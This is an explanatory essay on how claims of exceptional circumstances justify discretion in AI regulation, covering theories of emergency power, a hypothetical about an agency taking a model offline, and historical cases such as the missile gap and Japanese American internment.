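# How claims of exceptional circumstances are used to justify discretion in AI governance

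## What a claim of exceptional circumstances says

Someone who claims exceptional circumstances argues that present conditions differ so much from normal ones that an ordinary rule should not apply. People have long made such claims about wars and epidemics, and they now make them about artificial intelligence (AI). They usually want discretion, meaning freedom to act faster than the rules allow, or in secret, or with powers that the law reserves for emergencies. Governments, AI companies and campaigners for AI safety have all argued this way, sometimes to regulate AI and sometimes to stop others from regulating it. The dispute over such discretion is much older than AI. John Locke defended a ruler's power to act for the public good without the authority of law, and Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception.

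In a hypothetical example of the argument, an agency that regulates AI has drafted a rule requiring developers to get its approval before releasing a powerful model. The public would normally have 60 days to comment on the draft. Then a company announces a model that finds and exploits flaws in widely used software. The head of the agency declares that the model "changes everything", cancels the comment period and puts the rule into force the next morning.

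Most of this follows real American procedure, but the regulator is invented, and Congress has not yet created one. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a binding rule must normally publish a notice, take written comments, consider them and explain the result. In *Executive Order 13563* (2011), the White House told agencies that the comment period should generally last at least 60 days. The Act also lets an agency skip these steps when it finds "good cause" to think them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025).

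The model in the story would be a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes whenever a better one appears, so legislators look for something they can measure. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any such threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. Yet the July text lets the responsible official raise the threshold but not lower it.

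Legislators are still writing these rules, partly because the technology keeps changing and partly because they disagree about who should write them. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, June 2026) compared a federal draft with frontier laws in California and New York and a bill awaiting signature in Illinois. The federal draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). By September, Congress had dozens of AI bills before it (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act. None of the three was yet law, and none would override stronger state laws.

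### Rules, discretion, exceptions and emergencies

Ordinary rules are general, published in advance and open to review. They include the procedures for making and changing rules, such as the 60-day comment period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) sets out the reasons for wanting such rules. A general rule is harder to aim at one person or company. When officials publish a rule before enforcing it, people can plan around it and know on what grounds they may be held to account. Review entitles those affected to a hearing before an independent tribunal and to reasons for its decision. Aristotle also observed that legislators make laws after long consideration, while courts decide cases at short notice.

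The US Supreme Court held in 2019 that a comment period gives the people affected fair warning and gives the agency a chance to avoid errors. In the imaginary case, a hospital's security staff might have commented that they planned to use the new model to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. Because the agency skipped the comment period, it doesn't know that its rule now stops them.

Discretion is the freedom to decide a case by one's own judgment where no rule dictates the result. The jurist A. V. Dicey and the economist Friedrich Hayek saw official discretion as little more than arbitrary power. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that modern government cannot do without it and that statutes can authorise and structure it. Davis was surely right that laws routinely grant discretion. A law against driving at an unreasonable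 speed leaves more to judgment than a numerical limit does, and a police officer can apply it without claiming that circumstances are exceptional. Such a claim matters when a rule would settle the question and someone wants to set the rule aside.

An exception is a case that a rule's wording covers but to which the rule does not apply. Lawmakers write some exceptions into law, as Congress did with good cause, but they may be unable to write them all. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's claim that nobody can list a legal rule's exceptions exhaustively. A written exception can also become routine. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that from 2003 to 2010 agencies issued 35% of major rules and 44% of minor rules without advance notice. They relied on good cause for 77% of those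 major rules and 61% of those minor rules, which comes to about 27% of all rules in each category. Many of these cases had nothing to do with danger, since the "unnecessary" ground covers rules on which the public has little or nothing to say.

Emergencies are a narrower category. Sorell, in *Emergencies and Politics* (2013), defines them as situations, "often unforeseen", that carry a risk of great harm and a need to act quickly to avert or reduce it. The word "often" leaves room for the many emergencies that people do foresee. An emergency is also different from the claim that one exists. In *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action* (2015), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein proposes studying who makes such claims, against what background, and to which audiences, who may accept, ignore or reject them. On that view, the agency head's announcement is a claim made to listeners, who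 can ask for reasons.

### The five premises

A sound argument for an exception needs five premises.

1. **Novelty.** Conditions now differ from those the rule assumed.
2. **Misfit.** Applying the rule now would do serious harm.
3. **Time.** Nobody can change the rule soon enough to prevent that harm.
4. **Competence.** The actor who asks for discretion will use it better than the rule would settle the matter.
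5. **Limits.** Someone can confine the departure and bring it to an end.

The agency head in the story asserted only novelty. The other four claims need their own support, and any one of the five can be false even if the rest are true.

Suppose the legislature expected such models, debated them, and still chose 60 days because it feared hasty rules more than late ones. Suppose it also refused to give the agency a faster procedure. Waiting may still do harm, and the agency may be expert, honest and willing to stop after one rule. But these are the conditions the legislature had in mind when it chose 60 days. The agency has a good argument for amending the statute, which it could have made the day the statute passed, but an exception would overturn the legislature's deliberate choice.

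Even if the model is as astonishing as the agency head believes, there is no misfit if the draft rule concerns the layout of developers' annual reports, because sixty days of debate about a form would harm nobody. Claims about AI often skip the question of misfit and go straight from the strangeness of the technology to the conclusion that a particular rule must give way.

Outsiders can check the time premise because it depends on dates. In the story, it fails if the legislature is sitting and would vote for a ten-day comment period by Friday. The American record on legislative speed is mixed. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, a model from the company Anthropic, moved her to support a federal bill, so at least one legislator responded to a startling new model through ordinary lawmaking. *Congress moves at tech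 pace*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reported that seven weeks passed between the discussion draft and the introduced bill. But an introduced bill has no legal force, and delays may continue after a bill passes. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology pointed to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of the incidents to report four years after Congress passed it. If the feared harm is weeks away, a new statute will probably come too late, though a shortened comment period might not.

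Sorell argues that emergencies which people have negligently allowed to develop excuse less wrongdoing than unavoidable ones. An agency that left its draft untouched for a year may truthfully say that it has no time left, but its claim is weaker because its own delay caused the shortage.

To claim competence, the agency has to show that its own judgment is better than the rule it wants to set aside, but claimants tend to argue only one side of this comparison. The rule here is a procedure for collecting what other people know. If the agency employs four engineers and relies on the company's own tests for what it knows about the model, the competence premise fails, no matter how new the model is or how little time there is. Tanguay-Renaud (2009), in *Making Sense of 'Public' Emergencies*, grants that governments are often best placed to handle large emergencies because they have money, force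 and expertise that others lack. He adds that this advantage is "merely contingent", because a weak state may not have it and a capable one may lack it on a given occasion.

The agency head might answer all this by promising that the rule is temporary. American agencies often do this through interim final rules, which bind from the day of publication while the agency invites comments and prepares a final version. The Congressional Research Service cites a Government Accountability Office finding that agencies did not respond to comments on about a third of the major interim rules they issued from 2003 to 2010. It also cites a later count in which no final version followed 69% of interim rules under President Obama and 82% in President Trump's first term. Some of those rules may have needed no revision, so the figures are weak evidence of harm, but they are much better evidence that calling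 a rule interim does not bring it to an end. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how agencies work, warned that comments made after a rule takes effect are less likely to make an agency rethink its basic choices, and that reversing the rule's effects may be impossible.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act handles the limits premise differently. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional suspension order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless officials renewed it, which would require a fresh finding.

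### Unprecedented, urgent, high-stakes, secret

"This changes everything" can mean that a situation is unprecedented, that it is urgent, that much depends on it, or that the facts must stay secret. People treat these claims as one, but each can be true without the others.

A case can be unprecedented, urgent, high-stakes or secret without being any of the other three. The first chatbot fluent in a language with two hundred speakers is unprecedented, but nobody has to act on it this week, little depends on it for the general public, and its makers will gladly discuss it. The next two examples draw on a 1998 GAO report, which illustrated the range of federal rules with the timing of bridge openings and the permitted levels of contaminants in drinking water. Changing a bridge's opening times before Saturday's boat race is urgent, but it is also routine, minor and public. A limit on a familiar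 contaminant that does its damage over decades is high-stakes, but regulators can take a year to set it and can work in the open. A company may guard the settings of an ordinary spam filter as a trade secret even though they are not new, urgent or high-stakes.

Fires and heart attacks are both urgent and deadly, but nobody suspends the law to deal with them. Sorell describes such emergencies as "domesticated" because firefighters and ambulance crews have rehearsed routines for them. Urgency and high stakes together are therefore a reason to prepare a procedure, and a reason to depart from it only when the claimant can show that it does not fit.

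Each word supports less of the argument than it seems to. "Unprecedented" supports the premise about novelty, and "urgent" supports the one about time if the harm would arrive before anyone could change the rule. "High-stakes" supports only half of the premise about misfit, because the claimant must still connect the harm to the rule. Secrecy supports none of the five premises and makes all of them harder for anyone else to check. None of the four words supports the premises about competence or limits, so a speaker who proves that AI is new, dangerous and moving fast has still given no reason to trust a particular official or company with discretion, or to expect them to give it back.

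### What claimants want, and who they are

The argument can be used to obtain speed, secrecy or emergency powers, and each has different drawbacks. When the imaginary agency cancels the comment period, it acts faster, but the public loses its chance to comment. If it also withheld the test results that alarmed it, outsiders could no longer judge whether the alarm was reasonable. If it ordered the company to switch the model off, it would be using a power that ordinary regulators do not have. Evidence that justifies one of these may not justify the others. For example, a danger that leaves no time for comments may be one that the agency could safely describe in public. The July FRONTIER Act kept the three separate. It required ordinary notice and comment for regulations, allowed developers to redact parts of their published reports for reasons including trade secrets and security, and put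 emergency orders in a separate section with a right to a hearing.

In the outline of a book, *The Politics of Emergency Claim-Making and its Alternatives*, Rubenstein lists public officials, journalists, scientists and activist groups among those who declare emergencies, and says that one thing they seek is exceptions to normal rules. Her 2015 article calls such claims "Janus-faced" because both the weak and the strong use them as weapons.

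Governments, companies and safety advocates are the main claimants in AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the Trump administration's argument that the United States must win a race against China and should clear away burdensome regulation to do so. The same government used an export order in June 2026 to take two AI models offline, so one claimant can seek fewer rules and drastic powers at different times. Companies have an interest in secrecy where publication would expose trade secrets, and the developer in the imaginary case could reverse the agency's argument by claiming that its model is so useful for repairing software that the approval rule should wait. On the safety side, Hashim and colleagues praised the SAFE AI Act, one of the three December bills, but objected that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which they considered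 too long given the pace of AI. The Commerce Secretary's power under the bill to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost at once.

The race argument and the complaint about 18 months support opposite policies, but both depend on the time premise. Each requires evidence of how much would change while a rule was in force, or while the country waited for one.

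## Theories of emergency power

The five premises set out what a claimant must prove, but not who decides whether the proof is good enough. Theories of emergency power are mostly attempts to answer that question. They differ on who may declare an emergency, what that person may then do, and who judges the result.

### The Roman dictatorship

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes the dictatorship, the Roman Republic's special office for emergencies. In a crisis the Senate could propose that the two consuls, who ordinarily headed the government, appoint a dictator. The consuls either chose together or drew lots to decide which of them would choose, but a consul could never name himself. The dictator commanded the army and the police and held the power of life and death. He depended on the Senate for money, and he could neither judge civil cases nor start an offensive war.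 He had to step down after six months, and nobody could renew his term. Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and according to Ackerman none of them broke the six-month rule.

The Roman dictatorship relied above all on the premise that emergency power would be limited. It also discouraged false alarms, because a consul who agreed that there was an emergency handed power to someone else. Modern officials who declare emergencies usually gain power by doing so.

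Julius Caesar's career is the obvious objection to the Roman system. The old dictatorship fell out of use after the Second Punic War, and the general Sulla revived it in a different form more than a century later. Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and dictator in perpetuity early in 44 BC. A defender of the system can answer that Caesar had to abolish the time limit to do this, which is evidence in favour of time limits. That seems right, but it also suggests that the limit held only while powerful men were willing to respect it. Ackerman has a more practical doubt. Consuls served for a single year, whereas modern voters choose experienced politicians to lead them, and replacing those leaders just as a crisis began would be odd.

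### Locke's prerogative

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) leaves emergencies to whoever already holds executive power. Locke defines prerogative as acting for the public good without the authority of law, or against it. He allows it partly because legislatures do not sit all the time and have too many members to act quickly. Legislators also cannot foresee everything, so a law that officials apply with "inflexible rigour" will sometimes do harm. In Locke's example, the law protects an innocent man's house, but if the house next to it is burning, pulling his down may save the rest of the street.

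These are the premises of time and misfit, and the example makes both easy to accept. The fire would spread before Parliament could act, and anyone can see the harm that obeying the law would do. Locke also needs the premise of competence, since he assumes a ruler who can tell what the public good requires. He says little about limits. Where no law applies, the executive may act until the legislature can conveniently meet, but Locke sets no such deadline for acting against the law.

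Locke expected the people to judge a ruler's use of prerogative. He thought they would seldom question it while it benefited them, and that in a dispute its tendency to help or harm them would "easily decide that question". If a ruler abused the power and refused to stop, there was "no judge on earth", and the people could only "appeal to heaven", which in practice meant revolt. This account covers rulers with broad support and rulers whose abuses become intolerable, but most disputed emergencies fall somewhere between the two.

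Locke also saw that even good uses of prerogative could endanger liberty later. He repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. A good king breaks the law for a good reason, and his subjects accept it. His successor then cites the precedent and claims the power as a right of the crown, to use as he pleases.

The law professor Oren Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, objects that Locke trusts rulers too much. Locke infers the public's consent in advance and in general, so nobody has to approve any particular breach of the law, and revolution is the only remedy for a bad breach. Locke's best answer is that the people may define prerogative by statute at any time. He argues that this takes nothing from the ruler, because the power always belonged to the people. But by his own account, they tend to do this after a ruler has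 already abused the power.

### Schmitt and Agamben on the exception

*Political Theology* (1922), by the German jurist Carl Schmitt, opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception" (translated by George Schwab). Schmitt argues that every legal rule assumes a normal situation in which people can apply it. Because nobody can say in advance what an extreme emergency will look like or what will end it, he argues, a constitution can do little more than name the person who may act. No rule can fully settle whether a real exception exists, so that person has to decide. For Schmitt, the sovereign is whoever decides, free of checks, both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it.

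A constitution might allow the president to suspend it "when a foreign army crosses the border". This would not cover a foreign power that shuts down the electricity grid without sending soldiers. The drafters could add cyberattacks to the list, but the next emergency may be something else. If they add "or any comparable danger", someone has to decide what is comparable, and the list no longer determines by itself when the president may suspend the constitution.

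Schmitt's exception goes much further than an ordinary emergency decree. Authority is unlimited in principle, and the state suspends the whole existing legal order. He discussed Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution, which let the president take "necessary measures" to restore public order and suspend seven listed articles on basic rights. Parliament could demand an end to the measures at any time. Most jurists thought the president could suspend only the listed articles. According to Schwab, Schmitt replied that the list limited which basic rights the president could suspend but did not restrict his other measures. In the autumn of 1933, after Hitler had come to power, Schmitt published a treatise that tried to give the one-party state an institutional form.

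Schmitt takes the premises of novelty and misfit to their extreme, since the old rules don't fit his exception at all. Competence hardly matters to him because he asks who decides, regardless of how well they do it. He does not use the premise of limits.

Schmitt's argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. Lawmakers can't list every emergency, but they can still specify in advance who may declare one, how long it lasts, what nobody may do during it, and which court hears complaints. Schmitt anticipated this answer and wrote that mutual controls, time limits and lists of powers would make the question of sovereignty less significant without eliminating it, presumably because someone could still push the controls aside. But someone strong enough can push aside any rule, and that doesn't make the rule useless or the person right. Gross considers Schmitt's theory unsound as a guide to what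 officials should do, but grants that it has some value as a description of what they do.

In *State of Exception*, the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben takes up Schmitt's subject as a critic of emergency government. He argues that the state of exception was meant to be provisional but became a normal way of governing during the twentieth century, and that it can turn democracies into totalitarian states. He calls it "the legal form of that which can have no legal form". *Legalizing Lawlessness* (2006), a review of the book, explains that he places it at a threshold where the inside and outside of the legal order blur. On this view, governments decide that there is an emergency and that it continues. They may do almost anything under the appearance of law, and courts are badly placed to judge them because they have suspended the law that courts would apply.

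Agamben disputes the premise that emergency power can be kept within limits, and he has some evidence, including the almost continuous American emergency that a Senate committee traced back to 1933. But his claim that the exception is now the normal way of governing is so general that it is hard to see how it would distinguish a 45-day order with a right to a hearing from imprisonment without trial. A follower of Agamben could reply that mild exceptions make severe ones easier, but this is a causal claim that needs evidence case by case. Gross suggests how it might happen: people get used to emergency measures, courts go on citing emergency rulings in ordinary cases, and institutions set up for a crisis outlive it.

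### Breaking the law openly

Gross would leave the law unchanged in a crisis but let an official break it. He is dissatisfied with the two usual approaches. One is to insist that ordinary law still applies in full, which he considers naive or hypocritical because governments facing disaster will break it anyway. The other is to change the law to allow emergency measures, and he fears that the changes will outlast the emergency.

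An official who believes that only an illegal act will prevent a calamity may go ahead, but must publicly admit that the act was illegal. The public then decides whether to ratify it, through an election or through the legislature, which might pass a law protecting the official from liability. Prosecutors can also decline to bring charges, juries can acquit, and a president can pardon. If the public refuses to ratify the act, the official may face a lawsuit, impeachment or prison. Victims may still be compensated even if the act is ratified.

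Gross's best illustration is *Little v. Barreme*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1804. During hostilities with France, Congress had authorised the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams ordered captains to seize ships sailing from them as well. Captain George Little obeyed and seized a ship under the Danish flag that was coming from a French port. The Court held that a president's order could not make the seizure lawful, so the limit set by Congress stood and Little had to pay damages. In 1807 Congress passed an act to reimburse him, which spared him financial ruin, but he couldn't have counted on that when he seized the ship.

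Gross relies on misfit and time to explain why an official might have to break the law. He leaves the public to judge competence afterwards, and relies largely on the official's fear of the consequences to set limits. The weakness of this model is that an official who is willing to break one law may also be willing to keep quiet about it, and Gross admits that critics can say his model does nothing to prevent this. His main historical example has the same weakness, since Thomas Jefferson believed that the Louisiana Purchase exceeded the government's constitutional powers but said so in a private letter.

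Gross replies that breaking the law makes most officials uneasy, and that uncertainty about ratification makes them even more careful. General Andrew Jackson paid a $1,000 fine for defying a judge in New Orleans in 1815, and Congress took 29 years to refund it. The deterrent is weaker today because, as Gross acknowledges, the federal government almost always pays when someone wins damages from one of its officials for violating the Constitution. Officials who know this take much less risk than Captain Little did.

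### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman wants the law to allow emergency powers but make them steadily harder to extend. He wrote after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and expected terrorists to strike again from time to time. In his view, such attacks do not threaten the state's existence, but they do cause panic, which politicians can use to pass permanent restrictions. He thinks emergency powers should reassure the public for a short time and then end.

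The executive may therefore act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, and for two weeks at most if it is not. After that, every extension needs a vote:

- a simple majority for the first two or three months;
- 60% for the next two months;
- 70% for the two months after that;
- 80% for every later extension.

The 80% requirement would begin six or seven months after the first vote. In a full US House of Representatives, 88 of the 435 members could then end the emergency by voting no.

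Ackerman expects the later votes on renewing an emergency to restrain a president from the start, because a president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the powers gently. The president also has a reason to hide whatever might embarrass the government, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority of seats on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. He would forbid censorship and any change to the basic laws on the legislature, the courts and the executive. South Africa has a simpler version, in which renewals beyond the first few months need the support of 60% of the National Assembly. When Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, which was enough to renew an emergency on its own.

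In Ackerman's scheme, the premise of time justifies only the first week or two of emergency power. After that, he relies on limits and lets elected politicians, with the opposition in a strong position, judge whether the other premises still hold.

In the subtitle of *The Priority of Morality*, the civil liberties lawyer David Cole (2004) accuses Ackerman of a moral "blind spot". Ackerman's scheme would let the government detain people on suspicion alone, and Cole argues that a vote does not make it right to lock up the innocent. Ackerman concedes that mass detention would violate the rights of countless innocent people, and proposes to compensate them in full. That is enough only if money can make up for this kind of wrong, and for many people it can't.

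Another objection, which applies whatever the emergency powers are for, is that a fifth of the legislature could end an emergency while the danger was still real. Ackerman criticises Poland's constitution for a similar problem, since it allows one 60-day extension and then ends the emergency regardless of conditions. He thinks that kind of gap between law and reality invites lawlessness. Under his own scheme, he argues, a series of devastating attacks would produce the necessary votes. After an emergency lapses, the majority needed to declare a new one also falls again in two-month steps. This probably works for dangers that everyone can see, but a legislature may struggle to reach 80% over a danger that only specialists understand.

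### Deference or legality

In *Terror in the Balance*, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges and legislators may offer ideas in an emergency but should have little power to block the executive. Courts should uphold any government action that has a rational basis, a standard that nearly all actions meet. Posner and Vermeule favor the executive because its hierarchy lets it act faster and more secretly than a court or a legislature, and because it commands people trained and experienced in dealing with threats. Under their approach, the executive decides both whether there is an emergency and how to respond, and outside judgment comes mostly after the danger has passed.

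Defenders of broad executive discretion in emergencies argue that the executive is the most competent to respond and that there is little time for others to deliberate. They play down the need for limits by disputing the usual fears that executives panic, shift the burdens onto minorities, and grow permanently stronger with each emergency.

The legal scholar Stephen Holmes disputes the idea that a need for speed justifies discretion in *In Case of Emergency* (2009). Like Sorell, he points to the routines that emergency crews prepare in advance. People under pressure make predictable mistakes, so urgency can be a reason to stick to a rule. Posner and Vermeule could answer that fire drills work because fires are much alike, and that nobody designed the ordinary procedures of government as emergency routines. That answer is fair only when the danger is unfamiliar. The executive's speed is also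 no argument against judicial review, since a judge can examine an official's actions afterwards.

In *The Constitution of Law*, David Dyzenhaus argues that the law can usually respond to a crisis without being set aside, in effect disputing the premise that law is unsuited to emergencies. Drawing mainly on court decisions from the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, he argues that law supplies a "moral resource" for governments under great stress, and that judges, legislators and the executive all have to take part in using it. A legislature can still give an official wide powers to act at once, provided that the official uses them under the law and answers to someone who can review their use.

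Vermeule poses the most awkward challenge to this view. *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law* explains that he considers American administrative law already "Schmittian". The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind the comment periods in the earlier example, has so many exceptions that it leaves "black holes" in which agencies can act free of legal constraint. If Vermeule is right, Dyzenhaus is describing an ideal that American law does not meet. But Congress wrote those exceptions and can narrow them. Some also leave agencies under some constraint, since an agency that claims good cause must publish its reasons, and a court can then read them. The greater danger for Dyzenhaus is a court that reviews all of the government's acts and approves every one, because this makes them look lawful without any real check.

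### A Friday evening

On a Friday evening, an official at an imaginary AI agency gets a call from a respected laboratory. Two of its testers say that a model released three weeks ago helped them break into a replica of a hospital's computer network. The developer has tried and failed to reproduce the result. A second laboratory can give an answer by Wednesday. The developer runs the model on its own servers and could switch it off within the hour, but several hundred clinics use it to manage their appointments.

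In a hypothetical case, a statute lets an agency order a model offline only after ten days' notice and a hearing. The legislature is in recess but could meet within two weeks. The June 2026 export order shows that governments do take models offline.

The official can ask the company to pause the model, or warn hospitals to watch their networks, without any theory of emergency power. The theories matter if the company refuses and she wants to order the model offline that night.

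| Theory | That night | Over the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | She reports the danger, and others appoint someone else to deal with it. | The appointee leaves when the job is done, and after six months at the latest. |
| Locke | She may order the model offline against the statute, if the executive has entrusted her with its power and the order serves the public good. | She has no fixed duty. The public judges the results, and the legislature may define the power. |
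| Schmitt | She may do nothing on her own authority. Only the sovereign may declare an exception, and may then do anything. | The sovereign owes nobody an account and decides when things are normal again. |
| Agamben | He offers no permission, only a warning that her order will have the look of law. | He would expect the government to renew the power and use it again. |
| Gross | She may break the statute at her own risk. | She must admit publicly that she broke it and accept the public's verdict. |
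| Ackerman | If a law on his model covers such dangers, the executive may act alone for up to two weeks. | A majority must vote to continue, after an opposition-led committee has seen the evidence. |
| Posner and Vermeule | The executive may act, and courts should not stop it if it has a rational basis. | Courts keep deferring while the emergency lasts. |
| Dyzenhaus | She may use only powers that the law gives her, such as asking a judge for a short order. | She must give reasons, and the company must get a hearing and a review. |

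The case is hard because the official's evidence is an unconfirmed report. By contrast, in Locke's example a house is already on fire, and Ackerman's emergencies begin after an attack that everyone has seen. Gross stipulates that the police are "absolutely certain" their suspect planted a hidden bomb.

If closing the model down for five days means that clinics go back to telephones and paper, while a real attack could shut down hospitals, even a one-in-ten chance that the report is right might justify a pause. But this reasoning supports a pause only until Wednesday, because the disruption to the clinics grows every day and the second laboratory's answer will soon remove the need to guess.

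Uncertainty also makes the official harder to judge afterwards. Suppose she orders the model offline and no hospital suffers an attack. She may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. People could not tell which by applying Locke's test of whether the act tended to help or harm the people, and voters asked to ratify her act under Gross's proposal would face the same difficulty. It is fairer to judge her by whether the evidence she had on Friday justified her order that day, but people can do this only if she recorded the evidence at the time. Ackerman's committees and Dyzenhaus's judges would ask for such a record. Posner and Vermeule would have courts check so little that even a thin record would be enough.

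Their argument from competence is also weaker here than in the cases they wrote about. They have in mind an executive with its own trained and experienced security forces. The official can act faster than a court, but everything she knows about the model comes from an outside laboratory and from the company that sells it.

Dyzenhaus's position is hardest to defend on Friday night itself. In the United States, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure without first hearing the other side, and the order normally expires within 14 days. But the agency would still need a legal claim, and it may not have one under the statute. If so, Dyzenhaus would have to leave the model running and blame the legislature for not providing an emergency power. Gross would let the official switch the model off and accept the consequences. His advice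 seems better for that one night if the evidence is strong, but worse as a policy, because the next official may be just as confident with weaker evidence.

The theories disagree less once the second laboratory reports its result. If the laboratory finds no danger, a judge following Dyzenhaus would lift the order on Thursday, and under Gross's proposal the official would have to explain why she broke the law over a false alarm. Under Ackerman's scheme, the executive could in principle keep its emergency powers until the two weeks ended. If the laboratory confirms the danger, the agency can soon act under the ordinary statute. Provided the official gave the company formal notice on Friday night, the ten-day notice period ends on the second Monday, when the agency can hold its hearing and order the model offline. She therefore needs an exception for ten days, and nothing she knew on Friday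 would justify a longer one.

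## What happened when past governments claimed an emergency

Historians can judge real governments, like the official in the Friday story, by the evidence available at the time, but historians also know what happened next. In every case, they can ask whether the claimed change was real, whether anyone could have checked it at the time, whether the government needed the power it wanted, and whether that power ended.

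### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American politicians, including Senator John F. Kennedy, soon warned of a "missile gap" that would leave the United States open to attack. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives the forecasts of the CIA and the Air Force, and the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* gives the agencies' joint forecast.

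| Source and date | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, late 1957 | 500 in 1960 |
| CIA forecast, late 1957 | 100 in 1960 |
| CIA forecast, early 1960 | 36 by the end of 1960 |
| Joint forecast, early 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| Actual number at the end of 1960 | 2 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

Soviet rocketry had leapt ahead, but the missile gap did not exist. The first American ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one. The CIA conceded in *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) that the official estimates had contributed to the crisis, but denied that they caused it. It partly blamed people who publicly compared what the Soviets might build with what the United States planned to build. The CIA was defending its own record, but comparing the most one side could build with what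 the other plans to build will usually produce a gap.

Voters had no way to check the claim, and even insiders could check it only slowly. In April 1960 a small group of government analysts reported that the Soviets had only one operational ICBM site, which contradicted the joint forecast. The first successful CORONA spy satellite narrowed the uncertainty that August, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, but definitive proof came only from another satellite in late 1961, a year after Kennedy had won the presidency.

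Those who warned of a missile gap with the Soviet Union wanted more missiles sooner, and Congress could pay for them through ordinary budgets, so nobody needed an exception to any law. The claim faded soon after Kennedy took office, but the build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs.

### Japanese American internment

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066. The order let the army exclude anyone it chose from military areas. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, about two thirds of them American citizens, and held most of them in camps.

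The United States was at war and had real fears of a raid on the West Coast, but the order to remove Japanese Americans from the coast rested on a narrower claim, that they were likely to help the enemy and that the army could not tell the loyal from the disloyal in time. Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the region, admitted that there had been no sabotage so far, but called this "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken". By that reasoning, no evidence could count against the threat, because both sabotage and its absence would confirm it.

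In his final report on the removal, DeWitt cited illicit radio signals to enemy ships, but the Federal Communications Commission had investigated such reports and found nothing to support them. A naval intelligence officer, Kenneth Ringle, had advised the government to judge people individually. Lawyers at the Justice Department tried to warn the Supreme Court about DeWitt's report in a footnote to the government's brief, but their superiors weakened the footnote. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld the exclusion by six votes to three.

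In the 1980s, Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher who had been held in the camps, found an original copy of DeWitt's report in the National Archives. In it, DeWitt had written that nobody could ever separate the loyal from the disloyal, so lack of time was not the problem. The War Department had removed that passage and ordered the original copies burned, while government lawyers told the Court that there had been no time for individual hearings. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983 and found in her 1984 opinion that the government had knowingly withheld information from the courts.

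Even without the hidden evidence, the dates gave reason to doubt the claim that time was short. Justice Frank Murphy pointed out in his dissent that nearly four months passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and almost eleven before the army had removed everyone. He also noted that Britain had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents individually in six months. Britain's example shows that individual examinations could be done quickly, but it is a weaker example of just treatment, because Britain went on to intern thousands of these residents in the panic of 1940.

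Hawaii is better evidence on whether the United States needed mass removal. Japan had attacked it, and more than 150,000 people of Japanese ancestry lived there, yet the authorities interned only about 1% of them. Hawaii was under martial law, itself a severe emergency measure, but Hawaii's case shows that removing a whole population was not the only option.

The army lifted the general exclusion in January 1945, and the last camp closed in 1946. Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each survivor $20,000. The legal precedent outlasted the camps, as Locke would have predicted. Justice Robert Jackson warned in 1944 that the principle the Court accepted in *Korematsu* "lies about like a loaded weapon", and the Court did not repudiate the decision until 2018.

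### The "new paradigm"

A draft memo to President George W. Bush, dated January 25, 2002, and written in the name of White House counsel Alberto Gonzales, described the fight against terrorism as a new kind of war. It said that "this new paradigm renders obsolete Geneva's strict limitations on questioning of enemy prisoners", referring to the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the treatment of people captured in war.

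The drafters of the Geneva Conventions had considered fighters who did not belong to a state's army, although much about al-Qaeda was new. It was a private network, and it had killed almost 3,000 people in one morning. Common Article 3 sets minimum standards for conflicts that are not between states, and forbids torture and cruel treatment. The memo also noted that setting the Conventions aside would reduce the risk of prosecutions under the War Crimes Act of 1996. Officials would have had less reason to fear prosecution for breaking the old rules if those rules had not covered the new situation.

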